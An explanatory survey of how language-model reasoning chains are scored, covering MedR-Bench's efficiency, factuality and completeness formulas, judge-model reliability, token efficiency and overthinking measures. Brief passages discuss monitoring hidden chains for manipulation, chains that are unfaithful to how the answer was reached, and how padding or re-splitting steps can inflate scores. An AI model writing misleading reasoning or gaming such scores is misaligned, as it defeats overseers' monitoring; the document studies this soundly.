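# Efficiency, factuality and completeness as separate scores for language-model reasoning

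## Chains of thought and how they are graded

Efficiency, factuality and completeness are scores for the reasoning that a large language model writes on the way to an answer. Efficiency is the share of steps that add something toward the answer. Factuality is the share of those useful steps that are true. Completeness is the share of the steps in a reference solution that also appear in the model's text. The scheme comes from MedR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of clinical cases, and related scores exist for mathematics, science and images. Graders usually check only a model's final answer.

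A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before or alongside its final answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it, so an intermediate result becomes input for everything written after it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, gives an example in which Claude, the company's model, finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude writes that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, that 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and that 147 = 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21.

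The computation behind a single token has a fixed depth, however hard the problem is. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) review results suggesting that a model cannot, in a single pass, reliably carry out procedures whose number of steps grows with the input, such as open-ended search. Writing intermediate text loosens that limit. In one idealized analysis they cite, a model that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps. They infer that no fixed number of steps suits every problem. A chain may therefore be long because the problem requires it, so length alone is poor evidence of waste.

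### Thinking text and answer text

Early chains of thought came from prompts that asked a model to work step by step. Reasoning models are trained to produce them. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which OpenAI trained to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can be very simple, as with R1, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules that check whether an answer is correct. In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note that rewarding outcomes was enough for such models to extend their reasoning without outside direction.

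A reasoning model produces a thinking text and then an answer text, which often includes its own shorter account of the steps. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the thinking text may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the user to read.

Several providers hide the thinking text. When OpenAI launched o1, it wanted to monitor the chain for signs such as manipulation of the user. That requires leaving the chain free of training on company policy or user preferences, and OpenAI did not want to show users text in that state. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Anthropic returns either nothing or a summary that a different model writes, and charges for the full hidden length in both cases. Its reason for encrypting the original, which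 it gives in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, is to stop others from training their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission. Google later moved to summaries too, over the objections of its users, as Drew reported in *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?*

This secrecy limits what outsiders can score. For a closed model, they have only the answer and perhaps a summary of the thinking. A summary that keeps the key ideas probably drops the repetitions and dead ends, so its efficiency score would be too high. Researchers who want the whole thinking text mostly have to use models they can download and run themselves.

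### From grading answers to grading steps

Accuracy is the share of final answers that match the correct answer. It is easy to compute and repeat, and companies usually use it to report progress. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. These figures don't show whether a solution contained two errors that cancelled out, or forty lines of repetition before the step that mattered.

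Grading the reasoning takes more work than grading the final answer, because the grader has to split the text into steps and there is no natural unit. A step may be a sentence, a line or a complete idea, and a sentence that states three facts can count as one step or three. Any score calculated as a share of steps therefore depends on how the text is split.

Many methods then compare the steps with reference reasoning, a list of steps written by experts or taken from a published source. Two standard measures, precision and recall, describe how well one list matches another. Suppose a teacher asks for the rocky planets of the solar system, and the correct list is Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. A pupil writes Mercury, Venus, Earth, Jupiter and Saturn. Three of the pupil's five entries are correct, so the precision is 60%. Three of the teacher's four planets appear, so the recall is 75%. A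 pupil who writes all eight planets gets a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

Completeness is a form of recall, which extra entries can never lower, so exhaustive lists score well on it. Efficiency and factuality resemble precision because both are shares of what the model wrote. But the grader judges each step on its merits, so a step can earn credit without appearing in the reference.

Reasoning steps are harder to match than planets, because the same idea can appear in different words. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early suite of automatic scores from Meta AI, turns each sentence into a vector of numbers and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. For a step *h* in the model's chain, the alignment with the reference is (1 + the highest cosine between *h* and any reference step) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. The "redundancy" score is the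 lowest alignment of any model step with the reference, which parallels precision. The "missing step" score is the lowest alignment of any reference step with the model's chain, which parallels recall.

Both scores are based on the worst step, whereas precision and recall are proportions. A chain with one irrelevant step can therefore get the same redundancy score as a chain with twenty. Similar vectors are also weak evidence that a step is true, since two sentences that differ only in a number may have nearly identical vectors.

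Many current methods instead use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written set of criteria called a rubric. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the full response, the correct answer and a rubric. The judge scored faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled these scores to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged them. Such scores can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Two models that were both 63.6% accurate on a set of mathematics problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 when the researchers scored only the 10% of each model's chains with the highest confidence, as estimated from token probabilities.

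Ten people labeled 500 samples to check the judge, which came within one point of the human score 78% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence of agreement, because two raters who picked from the five scores at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time. Faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 or above. Either chains that are good in one of these respects tend to be good in the others, or the judge was in effect scoring overall quality three times. Factuality correlated with the other qualities at only 0.35 to 0.61, which supports reporting it separately. Judge models' scores can also depend on features that have little to do with quality, such as length.

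### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A reader of a chain of thought may want to know whether the answer is right (accuracy), whether the steps are true (factuality), whether each step follows from the previous ones (validity), or whether the written steps produced the answer (faithfulness). Even in trivial cases, a chain of thought can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

Two models might both answer correctly that penguins cannot fly, but with different flaws in their reasoning. One writes that penguins are birds and eat fish, and therefore cannot fly. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The other writes that no swimming bird can fly and that penguins are swimming birds, so penguins cannot fly. This conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false, because ducks swim and fly.

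A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when it has no other faults. Suppose the user mentions that a teacher has already said no, and the model's answer depends on that remark alone. The chain may still contain a flawless account of wing size and body weight, and nobody could detect the problem by reading it. An investigator would have to intervene, for instance by deleting the remark and checking whether the answer changes. OpenAI likewise qualified its hopes for monitoring o1's chain of thought with the phrase "assuming it is faithful and legible".

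Efficiency, factuality and completeness are measures of the written chain of thought, not of what happened inside the model. A chain could get full marks on all three even if it played no part in producing the answer.

The literature has more criteria than these, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, sort them into four:

- Factuality covers agreement with the facts in the question and with reliable outside knowledge. If a source document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, a step that has 1789 fails.
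- Validity means that a step contains no logical error. In some work this means that earlier steps imply it, or at least do not contradict it. In mathematics it usually means that the calculation is correct.
- Coherence means that earlier steps supply what a step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if the 42 came from nowhere.
- Utility means that a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. A grader can check whether the step belongs to a known solution, or have a model continue from that point many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer.

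The three-score scheme keeps factuality mostly unchanged but applies it only to useful steps. Efficiency is closest to utility, but the two can disagree. A step that repeats an earlier one should barely change the success rate of the continuations, so it can score high on utility by that method, but it counts as waste under efficiency.

None of the four criteria really measures completeness, since they apply to steps that are present. Checking coherence reveals a gap only where a later step relies on the missing material, and people disagree about what a chain may leave out. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one team of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary to an explanation, while another marked it as unnecessary.

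Papers define the same terms differently, which makes them hard to compare, and "faithfulness" is the worst case. Golovneva and colleagues use it to mean that the steps align with the text of the problem. Pathak and colleagues adopt the four criteria from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey but replace validity with "faithfulness", which they define as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues use the word to mean that one step genuinely depends on another, which they test by making controlled changes to the chain. They warn that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently endorse it even when one step does not imply the next. Nwadike and colleagues use the terms more clearly, treating faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluation.

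### History: 2022 to 2025

Step-level scoring began with short texts. Chain-of-thought prompting became a standard technique in 2022, and that December Golovneva and colleagues published ROSCOE, with 18 metrics and nine types of reasoning error, including redundancy, repetition and missing steps. Their opening example is five short sentences from GPT-3 about whether a traveler will be near the Pacific Ocean at the weekend. The successors that Lee and Hockenmaier list include ReCEval in 2023, which measured how much each step helps predict the answer, and then classifiers trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. Some of these learned from costly human labels. Others, such as Math-Shepherd in 2024, learned from how often continuations of a step reached the correct answer. Judge models, with or without special training, were a more flexible alternative. Then o1 in September 2024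 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 produced long chains with checks, reversals and abandoned attempts. Lee and Hockenmaier concluded that existing evaluators did not suit such chains, which are often too long for a judge model to process. A single score for each step also fails to distinguish mistakes the model soon corrects from those it never corrects.

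## How efficiency, factuality and completeness are calculated

MedR-Bench mostly avoids the problem of very long thinking texts, because it asks each model for a step-by-step account in its answer and scores that. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built the benchmark from case reports, journal articles in which doctors describe a single patient. They started with 3,817 reports from PubMed Central's open-access collection, all published after July 2024, so the tested models were less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o then discarded reports that were not about diagnosis or treatment and rewrote the rest in a fixed format.

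That left 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. Rare diseases account for 656 of the cases. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes the benchmark with the same split.

### Cases, references and settings

Each case has a summary of the patient, a line of reasoning, and a final diagnosis or treatment. The reasoning comes from the discussion section of the case report, where doctors explain which conditions they considered and why they rejected most of them. GPT-4o summarizes this discussion, then divides the summary into at most ten steps, each with one conclusion. These steps are the reference reasoning. GPT-4o is instructed to count the final answer as a step, so a chain that states the correct diagnosis has usually already covered one reference step. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic conversion may have introduced errors.

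The benchmark has three clinical stages. In examination recommendation, the model receives the patient's history and physical examination but no test results, and it has to request the tests it needs. A second model, again GPT-4o, has the full record and returns the requested results if the record contains them. In diagnosis, the tested model names the disease. In treatment planning, it receives the whole case, including the correct diagnosis, and proposes a treatment.

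For diagnosis, the settings differ in how much the model knows:

- In the "1-turn" setting, the model requests tests once and makes a diagnosis from the results that come back.
- In the "free-turn" setting, it can make further requests, up to a limit of five rounds.
- In the "oracle" setting, it receives every test result in the case from the start.

The oracle setting can be very easy. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has a painless lump on the vulva. The summary the models received includes a biopsy report that identifies the lump as a leiomyoma, a benign tumor of smooth muscle, and the correct answer is "vulval leiomyoma".

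The reference steps draw on all the test results in every setting, so completeness depends partly on what information the model has. A model in the 1-turn setting that never requested a genetic test can't cover the step that interprets the result, however well it reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini covered 51% of the reference steps in the 1-turn setting and 75% in the oracle setting, and at least some of that gap must come from missing information. Examination recommendation has no completeness score because case reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered each test.

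### From steps to verdicts

The prompt tells the tested model to put each logical step in a separate, numbered paragraph. The Reasoning Evaluator, a series of GPT-4o prompts combined with a web search, then evaluates these steps. For DeepSeek-R1, whose thinking text is open, Qiu and colleagues scored both that text and the answer text.

The first prompt sorts each step into one of four categories. GPT-4o sees the step, all the steps before it, the patient's record and the goal of the reasoning. Suppose the patient is a woman who feels tired and cold and has gained weight. Her chain might contain a step of each kind:

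- **Citation** restates the record. "The patient has gained six kilograms."
- **Repetition** restates an earlier step. "As noted above, her thyroid seems underactive."
- **Redundancy** adds something new that does not help. "The thyroid gland is shaped like a butterfly."
- **Reasoning** adds information or a conclusion that brings the answer closer. "Together, these symptoms suggest an underactive thyroid."

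Only steps in the last category count as effective. If a step fits several categories, GPT-4o has to choose the one that best fits what the step contributes to the goal. A step that restates three laboratory values and then draws one conclusion from them will therefore probably be classified as reasoning.

One published example concerns the treatment of a man with a rare disorder that makes his skin extremely fragile. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text had nine steps. The first only summarized his record, so the text's efficiency was 8/9, or 0.89. The explanation in the answer text had five steps, all effective, so its efficiency was 1.

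The fact check comes next and applies only to effective steps. GPT-4o writes search terms for the medical claims in the step, a search engine returns its top three pages, and GPT-4o summarizes them. It then judges whether the step is correct, using the summary, the patient's record and its own medical knowledge. If these are not enough to reach a verdict, it can request another search.

In a case of Traboulsi syndrome, a genetic disorder that displaces the lens of the eye, DeepSeek-R1 wrote four effective steps. In the last one, it ruled out two similar syndromes because the patient had no cardiovascular or metabolic abnormalities. The absence of these abnormalities isn't enough to exclude either syndrome, so the factuality score was 3/4.

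In the last stage, GPT-4o answers yes or no to whether the model's chain contains each reference step. The standard is lenient because, under the prompt, a reference step counts as present if its content is "the same as or related to" a step in the chain. GPT-4o also searches the whole chain, including steps it has already classified as ineffective or false, so a restatement of the record or a false statement can count as a match for a reference step.

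The leiomyoma case shows how lenient the matching can be. One of its six reference steps rules out a lipoma, a lump of fat, because it would be softer and look different on ultrasound. DeepSeek-R1's chain never mentions a lipoma, yet it scored 1 for completeness. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same correct diagnosis but scored 0.67 for completeness, or four of the six reference steps. Its efficiency was 0.80, compared with 1 for DeepSeek-R1, and both models scored 1 for factuality.

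### Three formulas with three denominators

Every verdict is a yes or a no, so the scores are simple proportions. Let N be the number of steps in the chain, E the number of effective steps, and T the number of effective steps that are true. Let M be the number of reference steps and C the number of these that the chain covers. Then:

- Efficiency = E / N
- Factuality = T / E
- Completeness = C / M

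The three scores have different denominators. The denominator of factuality is E, the number of effective steps, and not N, the number of all steps. A score of 90% therefore means that 90% of the effective steps are true, and the remaining steps in the chain are not checked. If a chain has no effective steps, factuality is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The denominator of completeness, M, doesn't depend on the model's text because it is fixed before the model writes anything.

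The numerators also differ. For factuality, T counts the steps that agree with medical sources, and for completeness, C counts the reference steps that appear in the chain. Qiu and colleagues compare factuality to precision and completeness to recall, but precision and recall count the same matches.

### How far people agreed with the judge

To check the Reasoning Evaluator, Qiu and colleagues sampled 100 cases for each of its three components and had four people review the verdicts. The reviewers agreed with 98% of the verdicts on effectiveness, 99% of those on factuality and 90% of those on completeness. GPT-4o also judges whether the final answer matches the correct one. A similar check found that these judgments were 96% accurate for diagnoses and 84% accurate for treatment plans.

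These percentages look better than they are, because most steps are effective and most effective steps are true. In the oracle diagnosis setting, the five tested models averaged 90% for efficiency and 94% for factuality. If those averages are roughly right, a program that labeled every step effective would be right about 90% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to choose judge models, warns of this problem in any test set where one label dominates.

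A common correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points out of 100 for every model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a medical study in which raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

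The agreement in MedR-Bench seems stronger than that. If the sampled verdicts had the same mix of labels as the oracle diagnosis results, where completeness averaged 78%, kappa would be about 0.89 for effectiveness, 0.91 for factuality and 0.7 for completeness. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across the ten studies in the healthcare review that reported it. So chance alone doesn't explain the agreement, but the estimates for effectiveness and factuality are high enough to raise the concern that GPT-4o's verdicts influenced the reviewers. The reviewers apparently saw those verdicts while checking them, and people tend to accept a plausible label. Labeling the same steps without seeing the verdicts would have been a harder test.

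The sample also contains few of the errors that matter most. If each case supplied one verdict, 100 factuality verdicts would include only about six false steps. If the one disagreement was over a false step that GPT-4o judged true, GPT-4o would have missed about a sixth of the false steps.

A 10% error rate in the completeness verdicts is large when the average scores of the five models all lie between 75% and 83%. Random errors would largely cancel out over 957 cases, but a tendency to answer yes would not. If that tendency were stronger for long chains, which contain more text that might seem "related" to a reference step, it would favor verbose models. The check can't show whether this happens because it gives only one figure per component, with no breakdown by length. It also doesn't test whether the reference steps are faithful to the case reports, whether a second run would give the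 same verdicts, or how the scores would change if the model divided its text differently.

### Two chains with the same diagnosis

The tired patient can serve for a full calculation. This is an invented case, and its reference reasoning has five steps:

1. Tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold suggest an underactive thyroid.
2. A normal blood count makes anemia an unlikely cause of the tiredness.
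3. Her level of thyroid-stimulating hormone is high. The pituitary gland releases this hormone, so the fault lies in the thyroid and not in the pituitary.
4. Antibodies against the thyroid point to an autoimmune cause.
5. The diagnosis is Hashimoto's disease.

Two models correctly diagnose Hashimoto's disease, so both have an accuracy of 100% on this case. The first model writes eight steps. One restates the patient's symptoms, and the other seven are effective and true. The steps cover reference steps 1, 4 and 5 but never mention anemia or the pituitary. Several of the effective steps, such as the remark that she takes no drugs that could slow the thyroid, have no counterpart in the reference but still count in full toward efficiency and factuality.

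The second model writes 20 steps. Two restate the record, three repeat earlier conclusions, and one describes the shape of the thyroid, which leaves 14 effective steps. Two of these 14 are false. The false claims are that a normal sodium level rules out adrenal failure and that healthy people never have antibodies against the thyroid. The chain covers the same three reference steps as the short chain and also rules out anemia, but both chains omit the pituitary.

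| | Short chain | Long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 7/8 = 87.5% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Factuality | 7/7 = 100% | 12/14 = 85.7% |
| Completeness | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

There are only five reference steps, so a single sentence about the blood count adds 20 points to the long chain's completeness score. One doubtful match can therefore change how two chains compare on one case.

### What added text does to each score

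Suppose the first model adds ten steps that repeat earlier ones. Its chain now has 18 steps, of which 7 are effective, so efficiency drops from 87.5% (7/8) to 38.9% (7/18). Factuality is still 7/7 and completeness is still 3/5. Pure repetition affects only efficiency, and enough of it would bring efficiency arbitrarily close to zero.

Other kinds of padding may not lower efficiency. If the model instead adds seven true side remarks, for instance that Hashimoto's disease is more common in women and often runs in families, a strict judge would classify most of them as redundancy. But under the prompt, steps with an "indirect effect" on the goal count as effective, so GPT-4o might accept all seven. The chain would then have 15 steps, nearly twice as many as before, and 14 of them would be effective. Efficiency would rise to 14/15, or 93.3%. The other scores would stay the same, except that completeness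 could rise if GPT-4o found one of the remarks "related" to a missing reference step.

If a model adds k steps and a of them are effective, the chain's efficiency changes from E/N to (E + a) / (N + k). Efficiency rises whenever a/k, the share of effective steps in the addition, is higher than E/N. The same addition can therefore raise one chain's efficiency and lower another's. Adding ten steps, eight of them effective, would lower the short chain from 87.5% to 15/18, or 83.3%, and raise the long chain from 70% to 22/30, or 73.3%.

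Factuality follows the same rule, except that only effective steps are fact-checked and counted, so a false step lowers factuality only if the judge considers it effective. If the short chain gains one false step that the judge considers effective, factuality falls to 7/8, or 87.5%, and efficiency rises slightly to 8/9, or 88.9%. If the judge considers the same step redundant, efficiency falls to 7/9, or 77.8%, and factuality remains at 100%.

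So the first verdict partly determines the second score. In the long chain, the judge could reasonably have called both false steps redundant, since neither adrenal failure nor the antibodies of healthy people has much to do with this patient. Factuality would then have been 12/12 instead of 12/14, and efficiency 60% instead of 70%, even though the text would still have contained the same two false claims.

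Efficiency also depends on where the model puts its paragraph breaks. The second model could merge each of its six ineffective steps with an effective one, leaving 14 steps. If the judge labels each merged step by its most useful part, efficiency rises from 70% to 100%, even though no words were cut. Factuality need not change, because the number of effective steps is the same. Completeness does not change either, because the judge searches the whole text when scoring it.

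Completeness is a form of recall, so adding text can't lower the score if the judge is consistent. A model can therefore keep adding attempts until it has covered every reference step. Even retracting a step makes no difference if the judge follows the prompt literally, because the prompt is only about whether the content appears. In practice, a judge model may be less reliable and might miss one relevant sentence among a hundred irrelevant ones.

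Cutting text has the reverse effect. If the first model deleted everything except the statement that the patient has Hashimoto's disease, its one remaining step would be effective and true, so efficiency and factuality would both be 100%. Only completeness would reflect the missing explanation. It would be 20%, because the final diagnosis is one of the five reference steps.

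## Efficiency and what counts as a wasted step

Under the MedR-Bench formula, a chain is efficient when most of its steps are effective. Other researchers call a chain efficient when it uses few tokens, when it stops soon after the answer is settled, or when little of its work leads to dead ends. The same chain can be efficient under one definition and inefficient under another.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, print a chain that makes a good test. The problem is to find f(0) for a function that satisfies f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x for every real number x. An open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved it in five steps:

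1. Setting x = 0 gives 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0.
2. Setting x = 1 gives 2f(1) + 2f(2) = 1.
3. Setting x = 2 gives f(2) + f(4) + f(0) + f(3) = 2.
4. Setting x = −1 gives f(−1) + f(−2) + f(3) + f(0) = −1.
5. By step 2, f(1) + f(2) = 1/2. Putting this into step 1 gives f(0) = −1/4.

The answer is correct, and the model never used steps 3 and 4.

### Counting useful steps

The share of effective steps here depends on how much of the chain the judge can see. MedR-Bench gives the judge model each step and everything before it, but nothing after it. Without the later steps, steps 3 and 4 look promising because each adds an equation that contains f(0), so the judge could well accept all five steps and give the chain 100%. A judge with the whole chain would probably reject two of them and give it 60%.

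A trained classifier can do the same job as a judge model. ReasonEval, a 2024 evaluator for mathematics, classifies each step as an error, a correct step that advances the solution, or a correct step that does not. A step's redundancy score is the probability that it belongs to the last category. A solution's score is the highest among its steps, so, like ROSCOE's redundancy score, it reflects only the worst step.

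The model also tried x = 1/2 in step 5 of the f(0) chain and gave up on it, but the same step contains the final result, so the attempt doesn't lower the efficiency score under either method.

### Correct answers per 1,000 tokens

Counting tokens requires no judge and no access to the thinking text, since providers report how many tokens a model generated even when they hide the tokens themselves. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define token efficiency over a whole benchmark:

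- Token efficiency = 1,000 × correct answers / total tokens generated

They add up all the tokens before dividing. Averaging a separate ratio for each problem would give too much weight to short, lucky answers.

A low value can have three causes. The model may run out of tokens before it answers, it may finish with a wrong answer, or it may simply write a lot. Kaiser and colleagues split the measure accordingly:

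- Token efficiency = 1,000 × (share of runs completed) × (share of completed runs that are correct) / (mean tokens per run)

They tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of artificial puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, changes their attributes through a long list of conditional rules, and ends with a question about one of them. Every model had 32,768 tokens for the puzzle and its response together. The rankings by accuracy and by token efficiency had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, for opposite reasons:

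| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 75% |
| Runs completed | 98% | 77% |
| Correct when completed | 78% | 97% |
| Mean tokens per run | 6,232 | 14,416 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.123 | 0.052 |

o4-mini's advantage in completion (a factor of 1.27) nearly cancels its disadvantage in correctness (a factor of 0.80), so almost the whole gap in token efficiency comes from length. But length depends partly on completion, because a run that hits the limit has used nearly its entire budget, so the 23% of Gemini's runs that never finished raise its mean length. With a larger budget, Gemini might have been much more accurate, but it's hard to say whether its token efficiency would have risen or fallen. Kaiser and colleagues therefore treat failures to finish as a property of the budget they chose, not of the model.

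The measure can also favor a model that uses few tokens but is often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 38% of the puzzles correctly but used 3,339 tokens per run. It therefore scored 0.114 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, more than twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

Some problems also need more text than others. Kaiser and colleagues measured the work each CogniLoad puzzle requires as the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes that apply to the person in question. The models used between 14 and 127 tokens per unit of work, so some are far wordier than others on the same task. Kaiser and colleagues could count the work because a program generated the puzzles, but nobody has a comparable count for a clinical case.

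Wordiness seems to depend partly on the model. When 14 open models were ranked on four benchmarks, their rankings by token efficiency were more consistent between benchmarks (median correlation 0.64) than their rankings by accuracy (0.34). With so few models, both figures are rough.

### How much of the end can go

In 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues measured how many tokens in a reasoning chain came before the first correct solution and treated the later tokens as possible overthinking. This method works only if the solution appears in the text. Later studies interrupt the model instead.

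Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut a thinking text after its first k steps and make the model answer at once. If the chain has N steps, and k* is the smallest k at which the forced answer is correct, then:

- Redundancy = 1 − k*/N

They applied this to 1,880 chains with correct answers, from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. Mean redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and problem set. In six of them, the median chain needed only its first step. On the hardest problems in the harder set, mean redundancy ranged from 46% to 85%.

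Individual chains varied more. One problem depended on where log x² is defined, and DeepSeek-R1 established in its first step that x can be anything except 0. It then wrote 85 more steps, in which it derived the same result again in several ways and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. The chain's redundancy was 99%. In a problem about converting between number bases, the same model needed all 45 of its steps, for a redundancy of 0%.

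In these figures k starts at 1, so the first step gets credit for the result even if the model could have answered with no thinking at all. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that case with six models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. Without any thinking text, the models averaged 69% on MATH500, the source of Zhai and colleagues' harder problems, but only 13% on AIME problems. So a good part of the redundancy on MATH500 probably reflects easy problems, and the opening step may contain very little.

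Guan and colleagues used 92,448 chains on mathematics, science and programming. They cut each one at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from every cut. Let P(k) be the share of correct answers after k steps, L(k) the number of tokens up to that point, and n the total number of steps. Here k* is the earliest point at which P(k) reaches its maximum. Then:

- Overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)
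- Accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. A higher overthinking ratio (the share of thinking tokens after the peak) did not mean a larger loss. MATH500 had the highest ratio (79%) and the smallest loss (1.8 points), while GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a ratio of 61% and a loss of 17 points.

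Both averages are probably too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the truth. If a model's real chance of success stayed at 50% throughout a chain, the best of 20 estimates from 16 answers each would be about 23 points too high on average. Most chains should be less noisy than that, because a model that has settled on an answer will usually repeat it. Still, when Guan and colleagues used 4 answers per cut instead of 16, the ratio rose to 74.7% and the loss to 11.07 points, which suggests that using more than 16 would lower both further.

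The ratio also covers chains that never lead to a correct answer. If P(k) is zero everywhere, the earliest maximum is at the start, and the whole chain counts as overthinking. A model that works on a problem it can't solve therefore gets the same 100% as one that could have answered immediately but kept going. Zhai and colleagues avoid this by leaving out chains with wrong answers.

### Work that never reaches the answer

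Liu and colleagues combine the logical structure of a chain with the model's own behavior. First, an annotator model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) finds, for each step and for the final answer, a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. Any step with no path to the answer is "off-path". In the chain about f(0), the answer follows from step 5, which follows from steps 1 and 2, so steps 3 and 4 are off-path. Graphs from three different annotator models overlapped closely, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means identical.

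Next, they measure how strongly the model relied on earlier text when it wrote each step. They compare its token predictions under different contexts by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each step, this gives two quantities:

- D₁ is the change in the predictions when the model sees all earlier steps instead of only the supporting ones.
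- D₂ is the change when it sees the supporting steps instead of no earlier steps at all.

Their sum, D, is the step's total dependence on what came before. Inefficiency is the off-path share of that dependence:

- Inefficiency = (sum of D over off-path steps) / (sum of D over all steps and the final answer)

The same quantities also give a score for faithfulness, the framework's other dimension. Unfaithfulness is the sum of D₁ divided by the sum of D, which is the share of dependence that the chain's logic does not explain. When Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert had endorsed its answer and told it not to mention the endorsement, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems.

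Inefficiency also changed as expected. On problems where the model's first chain had off-path steps, an instruction to avoid unnecessary reasoning lowered inefficiency from 36% to 18%, and an instruction to elaborate on the unused ideas raised it to 49%.

Efficiency was only weakly or inconsistently linked to correctness. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer came from a less efficient chain than a randomly chosen right answer, minus the probability of the reverse. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Deleting all off-path steps and generating the answer again changed accuracy by less than half a point in eight of the ten combinations, and lowered it by 1.3 and 3.3 points in the other two. So accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a chain is off-path, and deleting off-path steps can't be expected to make a model more accurate.

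One result fits this conclusion less well. Most of the experiments required a fixed layout of numbered steps, but when a model chose its own layout, Cliff's delta on the mathematics problems was 0.31. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with their other findings, but they tested free layout, which is how models normally write, with only one model on one dataset. Their models also wrote only a few hundred to about a thousand tokens per problem, so the weak association may not hold for reasoning texts ten times as long.

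### Four verdicts on one chain

The four definitions give the following results for the chain about f(0):

| Definition | What counts as waste | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effective steps | Steps 3 and 4, if the judge knows that they lead nowhere | 60% effective, otherwise 100% |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | Length in general (915 tokens) | 1.09 |
| Part of the end that can go | Steps 3, 4 and 5 | 60% redundant |
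| Dependence in off-path steps | Steps 3 and 4 | 32% inefficient |

The third result assumes that the model, if stopped after step 2, could combine the two equations without writing anything down. If it couldn't, redundancy would be 0%. The definitions differ most clearly on step 5. It is essential under the first and last definitions because it contains the solution, but the model may not have needed to write it.

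Redundancy also depends on the order of the steps, because cutting a chain only from the end never counts a dead end near the beginning as waste. If the model had tried x = 2 and x = −1 first, the required prefix would be four of the same five steps, and redundancy would drop from 60% to 20%.

Off-path dependence has the opposite problem. The first step of a chain has no earlier steps to depend on, so its D is zero, and a long, irrelevant opening paragraph adds no penalty.

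Efficiency differs from brevity because much of a short chain can still be a detour. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to solve the f(0) problem efficiently, it shortened its text from 915 to 668 tokens, and correct answers per 1,000 tokens rose from 1.09 to 1.50. But it still wrote out both unused equations, though more concisely. The share of effective steps would therefore be the same as before, and inefficiency fell only from 32% to 29%.

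### Hard cases

Whether a step is wasted can depend on who is supposed to need it and on whether it is judged before or after the answer is known.

A second check that finds no error may still be well worth doing, since the answer isn't known to be right beforehand. Measures based on cutting the end of the reasoning count such a check as waste because it didn't change the answer. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong at first, and checking corrects half of the errors. Then 95% of checks change nothing, but without them accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

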